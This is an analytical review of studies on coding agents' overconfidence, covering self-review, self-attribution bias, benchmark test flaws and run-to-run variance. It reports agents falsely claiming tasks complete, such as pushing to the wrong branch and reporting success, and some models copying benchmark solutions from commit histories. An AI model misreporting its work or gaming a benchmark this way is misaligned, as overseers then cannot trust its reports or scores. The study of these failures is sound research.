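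Reviewers could test whether a patch works by running the code, but those in the study by Kaddour and colleagues could only read, so they saw no test results. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark of code-review agents, found that agents able to run code spent only 8% of their turns doing so, and 75% reading and searching. In one task, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both stated what the condition was meant to do.

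Much newer models also struggle to review finished code. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, had ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, review 2,180 implementations each. Half passed hidden tests and half failed, and each failing one was matched with a passing one that the same model had written for the same request. The reviewers were right 53% of the time. The four Claude models, two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations.

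The three OpenAI models in this test made the opposite error, rejecting between 41% and 58% of the correct implementations. Half the code was correct, so their verdicts can't have been much too favourable overall. This weakens the case that after-the-fact judgements are always too generous, although the reviewers gave verdicts instead of probabilities and mostly read other models' code. The more consistent finding is that both lenient and strict reviewers had trouble telling correct code from wrong code.

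### Whether models go easy on their own patches

The high estimates could come from favouritism, because each model reviews its own patches. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 25 tasks by having GPT and Gemini review each other's patches as well as their own. GPT's estimates averaged 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's. Gemini's estimates averaged 72% for its own patches and 91% for GPT's. All four averages were too high, and Kaddour and colleagues conclude that favouritism can't explain the overconfidence.

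The results support that conclusion, but they also cast doubt on whether GPT favoured its own patches. Both reviewers rated GPT's patches about 20 points higher than Gemini's. GPT's pass rate on the full set of 100 tasks was also 13 points higher, so both reviewers may have been responding to a real difference in quality. Claude did not take part in this test.

A model might still rate a patch more favourably because it has just written it, regardless of the patch's style. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect by changing where the patch appeared in the conversation. They had each model write patches in one pass for SWE-bench issues that a weaker Llama model had failed to fix, and ran the official tests on each patch. The model then rated the patch's correctness on a ten-point scale, either in the same response, in a follow-up turn, or in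 a new conversation where the user's message contained the patch.

When GPT-5 rated its own patches, its ratings had an AUROC of 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in a follow-up turn and 0.89 in the same response. The AUROC fell because its ratings rose more for wrong patches than for correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4 kept an AUROC of 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's patches, even when the conversation presented them as its own earlier output, so the prompt's layout can't be the whole cause of the drop. Stating who wrote a patch made little difference. In a related test on insecure code, a model's average scores typically stayed within half a point of each other whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or no one as the author.

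An AUROC of 0.99 is much better than every other result on patch review here. A model that writes a patch in one pass, without running anything, may make mistakes that are easy to spot, and the selection of issues may also have raised the score. The study is therefore better evidence about the effect of the conversation than about how reliable review is in general. Its ratings aren't probabilities, so they can't be used to calculate an overconfidence gap.

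The effect could have contributed to the rising confidence of the Sonnet models, which estimated within their own sessions, but Khullar and colleagues did not study sessions with many turns. It can't account for most of the overconfidence after the work, because the reviewers in the study by Kaddour and colleagues worked in a fresh context, which should have protected them, and still overestimated success by 34 to 55 points. A fresh context does seem to help. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) found that a review in a new session worked better than a second review in the session that produced the work, though the language of the review also differed.

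### Wrong patches that arrive without a warning

An agent that misunderstands an issue may not discover its mistake while working on it. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times on each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, ten from each of five Python projects, and compared how often the agents submitted a patch with how often the patch passed the tests. In a "silent semantic failure", the agent submits a patch on all five runs of a task and none passes.

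| Model | Runs with a submitted patch | Runs that passed | Tasks with silent semantic failure | Share of failed runs from these tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 | 80% |

In one task, the astropy library was silently converting a certain kind of array when a user added it to a table, and the fix was to remove four lines. Claude interpreted the task as keeping the conversion and adding a warning. It spent 30 to 50 steps on this in each of its five runs, and all five patches failed. GPT-5 made the same mistake in about seven steps.

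Mehta argues that such failures come from a consistent misreading of the issue rather than random slips, because the five wrong patches for a task resemble one another. On a scale where 1 means identical, their average similarity ranged from 0.80 to 0.91 depending on the model, compared with 0.48 to 0.57 for patches from different tasks. This comparison makes the evidence look stronger than it is, since any two patches for the same bug are likely to edit the same file. Stronger evidence is that, for most tasks, either all five runs passed or none did, as expected if the reading of the issue decides the outcome. A model that checked its answer by solving the task again would usually get the same answer and become more confident in it.

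Testing its own work may not help a model either, because a test written from a misreading checks for the wrong behaviour. When Mehta had GPT-5 write and run a failing test before editing any code, its success rate stayed at 44%. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend a feature in stages, the code passed the hidden tests in 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing. Within the same tasks and stages, the hidden pass rate was 52.9% when the agent's own tests passed and 47.9% when they failed. An agent that treats passing its own tests as strong evidence of success will therefore be overconfident.

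Even a sound test may cover only part of the job. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported that it was done. But it had pushed to a new branch instead of the one tracked by the pull request it was supposed to update. Of the false claims the study collected from agents' reports, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. The sample contains only false claims, so it can't show how often agents make them.

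Mehta never asked the models for a probability, and submitting a patch is weak evidence of confidence when the instructions are to fix a bug. In a further test, the right response was to change nothing. Mehta applied the correct fix to ten tasks before giving the agents the original bug reports, so an agent that tried to reproduce the bug would have found it gone. Across 50 runs per model, the agents edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of cases. GPT-5 did best, leaving the code alone in 40% of its runs.

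## Whether the gap reflects hard benchmarks rather than a bias in the model

The largest gaps so far come from SWE-bench Pro, where the models failed 65% to 78% of the tasks. The gap might come from researchers' choice of hard tasks rather than from a bias in the models. This explanation is based on an arithmetical limit and the hard-easy effect from psychology.

### How much room the success rate leaves

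Call the success rate b. Since the mean estimate must lie between 0 and 1,

−b ≤ gap ≤ 1 − b

On a benchmark where a model succeeds 22% of the time, it can be underconfident by at most 22 points but overconfident by up to 78. On one where it succeeds 95% of the time, it can be underconfident by up to 95 points but overconfident by at most 5. A forecaster who picked percentages at random, averaging 50%, would be 28 points overconfident on the first benchmark and 45 points underconfident on the second.

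These are only limits, though, and a gap of zero is possible at any success rate. A model that solves 22% of its tasks could give an average estimate of 22%, so the arithmetic can't explain why the estimates are high. It does mean that gaps from different benchmarks are hard to compare.

Comparing predicted with actual failures is fairer. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex's advance estimates implied 30 failures in 100 tasks, and it had 65. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 36 and had 73. Both predicted about half as many failures as occurred. Gemini 3 Pro predicted one and had 78.

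Task selection can further limit the possible size of the gap. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, the study of open conjectures, the model drew up the list of problems and kept only those it gave at least a 50% chance of settling. Its mean estimate therefore had to be at least 50%, and because it settled only 10% of the problems, the gap had to be at least 40 points. The actual gap was 51 points. The study can't show what estimates the model would have given for the conjectures it left out. Selecting problems with high estimates also tends to favor those whose chances the model has overestimated.

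### The hard-easy effect

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) trace the hard-easy effect in people to a 1977 paper by the psychologists Lichtenstein and Fischhoff. They argue that the simplest explanation is regression to the mean. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does when tasks get harder or easier. If accuracy falls by 40 points and confidence by only 10, the gap grows by 30 points.

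Suppose a model's true chance of solving a task is q, and it always states

0.70 + 0.25 × (q − 0.5)

The model estimates a 70% chance of success on a task it has a 50% chance of solving. For each percentage point its true chance rises or falls, its estimate moves a quarter of a point in the same direction.

| True chance q | Stated estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.63 | +0.41 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | +0.20 |
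| 0.77 | 0.77 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.10 |

The same model with the same rule appears very overconfident on the hardest tasks and underconfident on the easiest. Testing it only on tasks from the first row would show a gap close to those found on SWE-bench Pro.

This model is biased at even odds, since it predicts 70% when the correct figure is 50%. But a perfectly calibrated forecaster can show the same effect. For example, a forecaster might get two kinds of task in equal numbers, solve 90% of the first kind and 22% of the second, and be unable to tell them apart. It would give every task a 56% chance, which matches its overall success rate. On a benchmark made up only of the second kind, it would be 34 points overconfident. SWE-bench Pro also selects for harder tasks, since it excludes trivial edits.

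This defence works only if the model's estimates are about right on average across ordinary software tasks, with errors on easy tasks offsetting those on hard ones, and if the model can't tell that the benchmark's tasks are unusually hard. Models plausibly do have some trouble telling. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) found it hard to predict six models' errors on SWE-bench Verified from the number of lines they edited or how they used their tools. A model with so little information about which tasks it will fail should give most tasks similar estimates. Those estimates should be close to its usual success rate, whether that is 30% or 70%.

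If hard benchmarks explain the gap, it should grow steeply as tasks get harder and turn negative on easy ones. Forecasters with similar success rates should also have similar gaps.

### Evidence from questions of graded difficulty

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions. Across the sets, the models' average confidence was 88% and their average accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on logic problems from the LSAT, a law-school entrance exam, where they got 58.6% right. On science trivia and reading comprehension, which were much easier for them, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

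Those sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues also wrote LifeEval, a test in which only the difficulty changes. Each question gives the model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability for any guess, so the results don't depend on when particular people happened to die. For the 1-year window, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%, a gap of +25 points. For the 20-year window, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%, a gap of −12 points. The hard-easy effect predicts this change from overconfidence to underconfidence.

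The size of the effect depended heavily on the type of model. Michael and colleagues measured how much the gap grew for each point of added difficulty. A model whose confidence never changed would score about 1, and the model in the worked example would score 0.75. The six chat models averaged 0.73, and Claude Haiku 3 reached 0.996. The five reasoning models averaged 0.17. Asking for probabilities therefore doesn't necessarily produce a strong hard-easy effect.

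The reasoning models scored 54.2% on LifeEval with an average confidence of 53.5%, while the chat models scored 52.8% with an average confidence of 66.5%. Difficulty can't account for the difference in confidence, because both groups answered the same questions with about the same success. But each LifeEval question includes the width of the window, which makes its difficulty easy to see, whereas a bug report rarely shows how hard the bug will be to fix.

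Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested 12 models on a standard set of tasks and a hard set, and compared each model's average confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with its accuracy. On the standard tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's confidence averaged 0.025 below its accuracy, and the other 11 models were overconfident by 0.10 to 0.41. On the hard tasks, all 12 models were overconfident, by 0.20 to 0.63. Each model's gap was 0.12 to 0.40 higher on the hard tasks than on the standard ones.

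These results support the hard-easy effect, but they only partly support the argument that hard benchmarks explain the gap. Eleven of the 12 models were already overconfident on the standard tasks, so their errors on easier work did not offset those on harder work. The size of each gap is weak evidence because it depends on the rescaling. The increase from the standard tasks to the harder ones is better evidence because both sets were rescaled in the same way.

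*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on physics, chemistry and biology questions at high-school, college and expert level. These older models tended to be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, as people are, but their confidence varied less with difficulty than people's did in a 2008 study by Moore and Healy. Xu and colleagues suggest that Llama and Claude fell back on a "standard" level of confidence, whatever the question.

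Their experiment also varied how they asked the model to assess itself. In one version, the model answered each question and gave its confidence in the answer. In another, it read ten questions and estimated how many it could answer correctly, without answering any. The table gives the ECE in percentage points for the hardest and one of the easiest sets of questions.

| Model | Expert chemistry, with answers | Expert chemistry, count only | College biology, with answers | College biology, count only |
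|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 51 | 22 | 1 | 17 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 52 | 22 | 4 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 49 | 16 | 4 | 4 |

The models got between 31% and 38% of the expert chemistry questions right under either method. At that success rate, underconfidence could contribute at most 38 points to the ECE, so an ECE of about 50 must include some overconfidence. Both versions used the same questions, so about 30 points of the error depended on how the researchers asked. For Llama and Claude, the count reduced the error on hard questions but increased it on easy ones, much as lowering all their estimates would. Only GPT-4o improved on the hard questions without getting worse on the easy ones.

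*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) gave six models multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. The models were more overconfident about rare languages such as COBOL and Prolog, and were well calibrated or underconfident about Python and JavaScript. This pattern resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overrate themselves the most. The paper reports a weaker effect when models had to write code.

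This pattern is weaker evidence of a human-like bias than the name suggests. If a model is about equally confident in every language, its gap must be largest where it performs worst. The paper leaves open whether the effect is purely statistical. Underconfidence about Python still counts against the claim that models always overrate themselves, since all the coding benchmarks with gaps reported so far use Python, alone or with other languages. But answering a question about Python is a much smaller task than fixing a Python repository, and success on one may be a poor predictor of success on the other.

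If models have a weak sense of difficulty, that would help explain why their confidence changes so little. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models took a graduate economics exam and rated how hard they found each problem. They recognised the hardest problems, but on the rest their ratings barely followed their success rates.

### How people do on the same questions

If difficulty alone produced the gap, people who found a test as hard as the models did should be equally overconfident. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people and chatbots on several tasks. One was a quiz about an unnamed university, with questions whose answers were not online, such as whether the women's basketball team had higher grades than the men's. After three practice questions with feedback, 110 people predicted how many of the remaining 30 they would get right, and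 each chatbot took the quiz 100 times.

| | Correct | Predicted beforehand | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52% | 60% | +8 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 54% | 76% | +21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56% | 59% | +4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64% | 63% | −1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47% | 60% | +13 |

ChatGPT-4o and Gemini had nearly the same success rate, but ChatGPT's gap was about 18 points larger. ChatGPT was also more overconfident than people, who did slightly worse on the quiz. In a separate trivia test, people got 52% right and predicted 51%. ChatGPT-4o got 63% right and predicted 78%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 73% right and predicted 64%. If difficulty explained the gap, we would expect people to have the largest one because they scored lowest, but they had almost none.

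The most extreme case came from a drawing game. After seeing five practice sketches with the correct answers, Gemini 1.5 Flash predicted that it would recognise 10 of the next 20, but it recognised about one. People predicted 13.1 on average and recognised 12.4, and ChatGPT-4's prediction and score were both close to theirs. When asked at the end to estimate their scores, people were more accurate than before, but both chatbots overestimated by more, with ChatGPT-4 estimating 16 and Gemini 14.

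These comparisons show that people and models can differ even when they find a task about equally hard, but not how an engineer would compare with a coding agent. People have long experience with quizzes and drawings, and most of the chatbots in the study date from 2024.

### A comparison on terminal tasks

The closest test on software work varies difficulty while keeping the model and prompt the same. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, tested three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and on TBLite, 100 terminal tasks that are more manageable for smaller models. The models were GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters; Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion; and Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training on terminal tasks.

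Each model saw only the task's instructions and had to reply with a single number, its estimated probability of completing the task. Suvarna and colleagues averaged five estimates per task and measured success over as many as 32 attempts. In the table, the predicted rate is the success rate plus the reported gap.

| Model | TBLite: success | Predicted | Gap | Terminal-Bench 2.1: success | Predicted | Gap |
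|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | +13 | 62% | 77% | +15 |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | +22 | 32% | 56% | +24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | +38 | 22% | 63% | +41 |

Success fell by 10 to 24 points on the harder benchmark, but the gap grew by only 2 or 3 points because the models' predictions fell 80% to 90% as much as their success did. Under the rule in the worked example, Qwen's gap would have grown by 15 points. These three models adjusted their estimates for difficulty about as well as the reasoning models on LifeEval did. But the reasoning models had almost no average gap there, while these three were overconfident by 13 to 41 points. Most of the gap on terminal tasks therefore comes from estimates that are too high overall.

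The models' predictions were slightly better on the harder benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, when measured by the number of failures. Qwen predicted about a third of the failures that occurred on TBLite and about half on Terminal-Bench 2.1. For GLM, the share rose from about 52% to 60%.

Comparing models also gives evidence that difficulty isn't the whole explanation, because the model with the lower success rate had the smaller gap. Tmax solved 32% of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and was overconfident by 24 percentage points, while Qwen solved 42% of TBLite and was overconfident by 38.

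The predictions tracked the benchmark's difficulty much better than they tracked the model's ability. On TBLite, success rates ranged from 42% to 73%, but predictions only from 77% to 86%, and the weakest model predicted more successes than Tmax did. On a task involving authentication for a web connection, GLM and Qwen both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none. A weak model that judges a task's difficulty well will still be overconfident if it doesn't allow for its own weakness. There were exceptions, such as a task about registering a machine-learning model, where Qwen predicted 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times.

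The comparison has several weaknesses. TBLite and Terminal-Bench 2.1 contain different tasks from different fields, so they differ in more than difficulty. Each has about 100 tasks, so the 2- or 3-point growth in the gap is uncertain by several points either way. Two of the three models are closely related. No model solved more than 73% of either set, so the results can't show whether the gap would turn negative on easy terminal tasks, as it does for some models on easy questions.

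The averages also don't show what happens within each benchmark. On TBLite, the three models' Brier scores were about 0.21, 0.30 and 0.40. Subtracting each model's gap from its estimates would bring those scores to about 0.19, 0.25 and 0.26, close to what each model would get if it gave its actual success rate as its estimate for every task. The models could evidently tell that one benchmark was harder than the other, but within TBLite their estimates did little to distinguish the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. There may still be a strong hard-easy effect from task to task.

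GLM's gap also depends on its harness, the software that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results. Its success on TBLite ranged from 73% to 84% across four harnesses, and it made its estimate without being told which one it would use. With the same 86% prediction, its gap in the best harness would be only about 2 points. Qwen solved 43% in its best harness, so its prediction would be far too high in any of the four.

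A cleaner test would compare easy and hard tasks from one benchmark, using the same harness throughout. SWE-bench Verified labels tasks by how long developers estimated each would take a person: up to 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours. If a model's gap were large and positive even on the shortest tasks, difficulty would be a poor explanation for it. If the gap turned negative on those tasks, that would support the hard-easy reading.

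### Gaps on a nearly solved benchmark

That test would no longer work well with the strongest models, because they fail so few of the tasks. The trade magazine R&D World (2026), citing Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026), lists SWE-bench Verified success rates of 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 and 95.0% for Claude Fable 5. In September, Anthropic released successors that it describes as better at coding.

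A model with a 95.5% success rate can overestimate that rate by at most 4.5 points, however poorly it judges its own work, so it could not show the 35-point gap that GPT-5.2-Codex had on SWE-bench Pro. The largest possible gap on SWE-bench Pro has also shrunk. R&D World gives Mythos 5 a success rate of 80.3% on that benchmark, which limits its overconfidence to about 20 points.

A small or negative gap on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that models have become better at judging themselves. A model that expects half as many failures as will occur is overconfident by 35 points when its success rate is 30%. When its success rate is 95.5%, it predicts just under 98% and is overconfident by about 2 points, roughly the margin of error for 500 tasks. At that same success rate, the model in the worked example would be underconfident by 14 points, using the same rule that made it overconfident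 by 41 points on hard tasks. If a newer model such as Claude Opus 5 underestimates its success, a high success rate could also be the reason, and this should be checked before concluding that the model judges itself differently.

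## Whether hidden tests and single runs are a fair yardstick

Hidden tests can reject a correct patch, which makes the overconfidence gap look wider than it is, or accept a wrong one, which makes the gap look narrower. Most studies let an agent try each task only once, so luck also affects the results.

### How a correct patch can fail

In one SWE-bench Verified task, the Python code checker pylint ignores type hints when it draws class diagrams. The developers' fix added a function called get_annotation, which the hidden tests import by name, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. If a model solves the problem with a differently named function, the tests fail with an import error.

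OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls such tests "narrow". Its other main category is "wide" tests, which check for behaviour that the task description leaves out. For example, a SymPy task describes one fault in the function nthroot_mod, but its tests come from a code change that fixed three. Models often fix the described fault but fail the tests for the other two. Correct code could also fail some tests in the original SWE-bench because of the operating system or Python version.

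OpenAI audited the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole benchmark. Of the 138, 35.5% had narrow tests, 18.8% had wide tests and 5.1% had other faults. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, but o3 solved those consistently, so at least some solutions can pass their tests. Epoch AI estimates that fewer of the benchmark's tasks are flawed, between 5% and 10%.

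OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing its 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of them. Investigating agents then examined each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agта-assisted review identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731), and the engineers identified 249 (34.1%). These figures could be too low, because neither review covered tasks the filter had not flagged.

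Most of the faults were overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions, even though SWE-bench Pro's task descriptions list extra requirements to prevent such problems. Tasks whose tests are too weak also count as broken, and they made up 4.1% of the benchmark in the agent review and 9.4% in the engineers' review. Excluding them, about a quarter of the benchmark's tasks have a main fault that could make a correct patch fail.

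### How a wrong patch can pass

Tests written for one code change may never run the part of the program that a different patch breaks. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) looked for such gaps in SWE-bench Verified. It added tests for code that the existing tests did not reach, then generated plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch those too. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

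Extra tests can also be unfair. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of this research, reports that Yu and colleagues found new tests tied to details of the reference patch on 53 of the 500 tasks. They revised or removed those tests before counting rejections, but the count still depends on their judgement of what a correct patch must do. Earlier checks, summarised in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), gave lower figures. On average, 7.8% of passing patches from three systems on SWE-bench Verified were wrong, and 12.75% of 251 patches from an older GPT-4 agent were wrong but passed.

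Loosening strict tests can let incorrect patches pass. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) gives the example of a relaxed pylint test that accepts any absolute path naming pylint. A correct fix passes it, but so would a patch that returned the wrong path, /tmp/pylint. The rise in scores under relaxed tests is therefore an upper limit on how many correct patches the original tests rejected.

Human review is stricter than either set of tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 patches by AI agents, of which 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. After adjusting for that strictness, METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of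 the AI patches that passed, which puts the agents' success rate about 24 percentage points below their test scores. In an earlier, smaller check, METR (2025) found that none of the 15 patches it reviewed from Claude 3.7 Sonnet was ready to merge.

If success meant a patch that maintainers would merge, the same predictions would produce a gap about 24 points wider. Maintainers rejected some patches because they broke other features or didn't fix the issue, but rejected others only for style. That standard is too harsh for the question the models answered, since a model can be right that its patch resolves an issue even if a maintainer dislikes how it is written. Unlike human contributors, the agents also couldn't revise their work after feedback.

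### How many false failures would close the gap

Let p be the mean estimate, s the measured success rate and f the share of failed patches that are really correct. If every passing patch is correct, the true success rate is s + f(1 − s), and the gap disappears when

f = (p − s) / (1 − s)

The table applies this to the after-the-fact estimates that Kaddour and colleagues collected on SWE-bench Pro. The last column gives the gap that would remain if the broken tasks were left out instead, a calculation explained below.

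| Model | Predicted | Measured | Failed patches that would have to be correct | Gap without broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% | +20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 71% | +44 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 47% | +20 |

To close the gap for the advance estimates, 54% of GPT's failed patches would have to be correct, 99% of Gemini's and 51% of Claude's. False passes raise the required share. If one in five passing patches were wrong, as on SWE-bench Verified, 69% of GPT's failed patches would have to be correct to close its after-the-fact gap.

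The 59.4% from OpenAI's first audit is just above the 58% needed for GPT, but the two figures measure different things. The audit covered SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 had trouble with, while Kaddour and colleagues drew tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro. The audit also counted flawed tasks rather than correct patches, and a patch that fails an unfair test may still be wrong.

The audit of SWE-bench Pro is a better comparison. By the engineers' count, about 34 of the 100 tasks would be broken. In the most extreme case, every patch for those 34 tasks was correct but still failed, which would make 52% of GPT's failed patches correct, 44% of Gemini's and 47% of Claude's. That would just close Claude's gap and nearly close GPT's, so we can't rule out faulty tests as the explanation for those two models from the audit alone. But this case is hard to believe, because the models would have to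 have written a correct patch for every broken task while failing many of the sound ones.

It is more plausible to assume that the models are about as good at the broken tasks as at the others, in which case the broken tasks can be left out. If no patch passed on a broken task, all 35 of GPT's successes came from the 66 sound ones, giving it a success rate of 53% on those. If its average estimate were the same on the sound tasks, its gap would be 20 points. By this calculation, faulty tests explain about half of GPT's gap, two-fifths of Claude's and a fifth of Gemini's.

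Even that probably overstates their effect, because models pass some broken tasks. The best score that OpenAI cites for the public tasks is 80.3%, so that model must have passed some of the tasks that the engineers called broken, amounting to at least 14% of the benchmark. Weak tests may account for some of these passes. Models can also have access to the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that looked almost impossible, and that on one of them it recalled a parameter the task didn't state, edit_only, from a later version of the Django web framework. On SWE-bench Pro, some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

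METR's maintainers provide a more direct estimate of f, but for SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue, or about 4%. With so few issues, the true share could be as high as 19%. The maintainers also rejected a third of merged human patches, so they may have rejected some patches that worked. Even so, the share would have to be far higher to close gaps like those on SWE-bench Pro.

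False passes matter more on SWE-bench Verified because strong agents pass most of its tasks. The stricter tests lowered the leading agent's score by 17 points. An agent that had failed all 82 flawed tasks would gain about as much if every one of those failures became a pass. For a strong agent, correcting both false passes and false failures could leave the gap between predicted and actual success roughly unchanged.

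Agents also wrongly claim success on a benchmark designed to keep instructions and tests consistent. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) built 69 long tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps, and took the instructions and tests for each step from the same source wherever possible. For example, a task on the Lua programming language used the language's specification and official test suite. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the step was complete and named no failing check or missing requirement. Steps with such a report failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. When Claude Opus 5.5 gave such a report, the step failed only 26% of the time. The reports aren't probabilities, but the results make it less likely that unfair tests are the main reason for the gap.

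### "Correct" and "passes the tests"

A model asked whether its patch is correct can reasonably ignore the risk of a bad test. But if it is asked whether the patch will pass, a well-calibrated model would account for that risk by lowering its estimates on a benchmark where many tests are unfair.

Kaddour and colleagues asked models for "P(success)" before the work and "P(correct)" afterwards. The prompt excerpts they published don't define success. Faulty tests are therefore a better explanation for apparent overconfidence in the later estimates, which were explicitly about correctness. Barkan and colleagues also asked about correctness, rather than passing tests, in their first BigCodeBench experiment and on SWE-bench Verified.

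Only the prompt in the contract experiment defines success as passing every test case. Each model could solve half of the tasks offered, yet every model predicted that it would solve more than half, so the overconfidence doesn't depend on a loose definition of success. But the failed half came from tasks that all the earlier models had failed. Tasks with faulty tests would tend to be in that group, and a model that can't see the tests can't tell which ones they are.

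### Luck from run to run

An agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Zeng and colleagues ran each model four times per task. Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 10.1% of its runs but solved 27.5% of the tasks at least once. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 18.5% and 31.9%. The two figures would be equal if a model always succeeded or always failed on a given task. With a 10.1% chance on every task, Gemini would have solved about 35% of them at least once. Its actual 27.5% is closer to that than to 10.1%, so luck played a large part in which tasks it solved.

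Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, analysed the sources of variation in success when two older Llama models each attempted 522 issues at least four times. Issue difficulty accounted for 53% of the variation and differences between runs for 42%. Only 4.6% came from one model being better suited than the other to a particular issue. Newer models may be more consistent, but mixed results are common elsewhere too. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), 379 of the 1,087 training tasks were solved on every repeated attempt, 138 on none and 570 on some.

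Luck in single runs doesn't bias the overconfidence gap. A model with a 60% chance on each of 100 tasks will solve about 60 of them in single runs, because lucky and unlucky results roughly cancel out. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a single-run score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Scores on 100 tasks would vary more, but not by enough to produce gaps of 34 to 55 points. Suvarna and colleagues averaged success over many attempts at each terminal task and still found large gaps.

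Luck limits the AUROC, because even estimates that equal the true chances of success won't always be higher for solved tasks than for failed ones. Shi and Assunção illustrate this with a model that solves 90% of easy issues and 10% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Easy issues then make up 90% of its successes, and hard issues make up 90% of its failures. If its estimates reflect only whether an issue is easy or hard, a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure 81% of the time, and the two tie 18% of the time. With half credit for ties, the AUROC is 0.90.

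The limit is lower when more tasks have middling chances. Suppose the true chances, q, are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the model states each one exactly. Tasks with high chances are more common among the successes, where the density of q is 2q, and less common among the failures, where it is 2(1 − q). The share of failed tasks with a chance below q is 2q − q², so

AUROC = ∫₀¹ 2q(2q − q²) dq = 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6 ≈ 0.83

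How well the result of a single run can be predicted depends on the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, Shi and Assunção predicted whether seven models' runs would succeed from how many of 16 other models had failed each issue, with an AUROC of 0.92. Most issues there must therefore be either very likely or very unlikely to be solved. In *DARE*, Lee, Jung and Nam (2026) also found that different groups of agents rank the difficulty of these tasks in much the same order, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.92.

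Kaddour and colleagues ran each SWE-bench Pro task only once per model, so the highest AUROC possible in their experiment is unknown. If it were 0.83, GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC of 0.62 for its advance predictions would be 36% of the way from guessing (0.5) to the best possible score, compared with 24% if a perfect 1 were possible. Luck makes the model look somewhat worse at predicting which tasks it will solve than it is, but most of the shortfall remains after allowing for this.

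## What models do when a failed attempt costs them money

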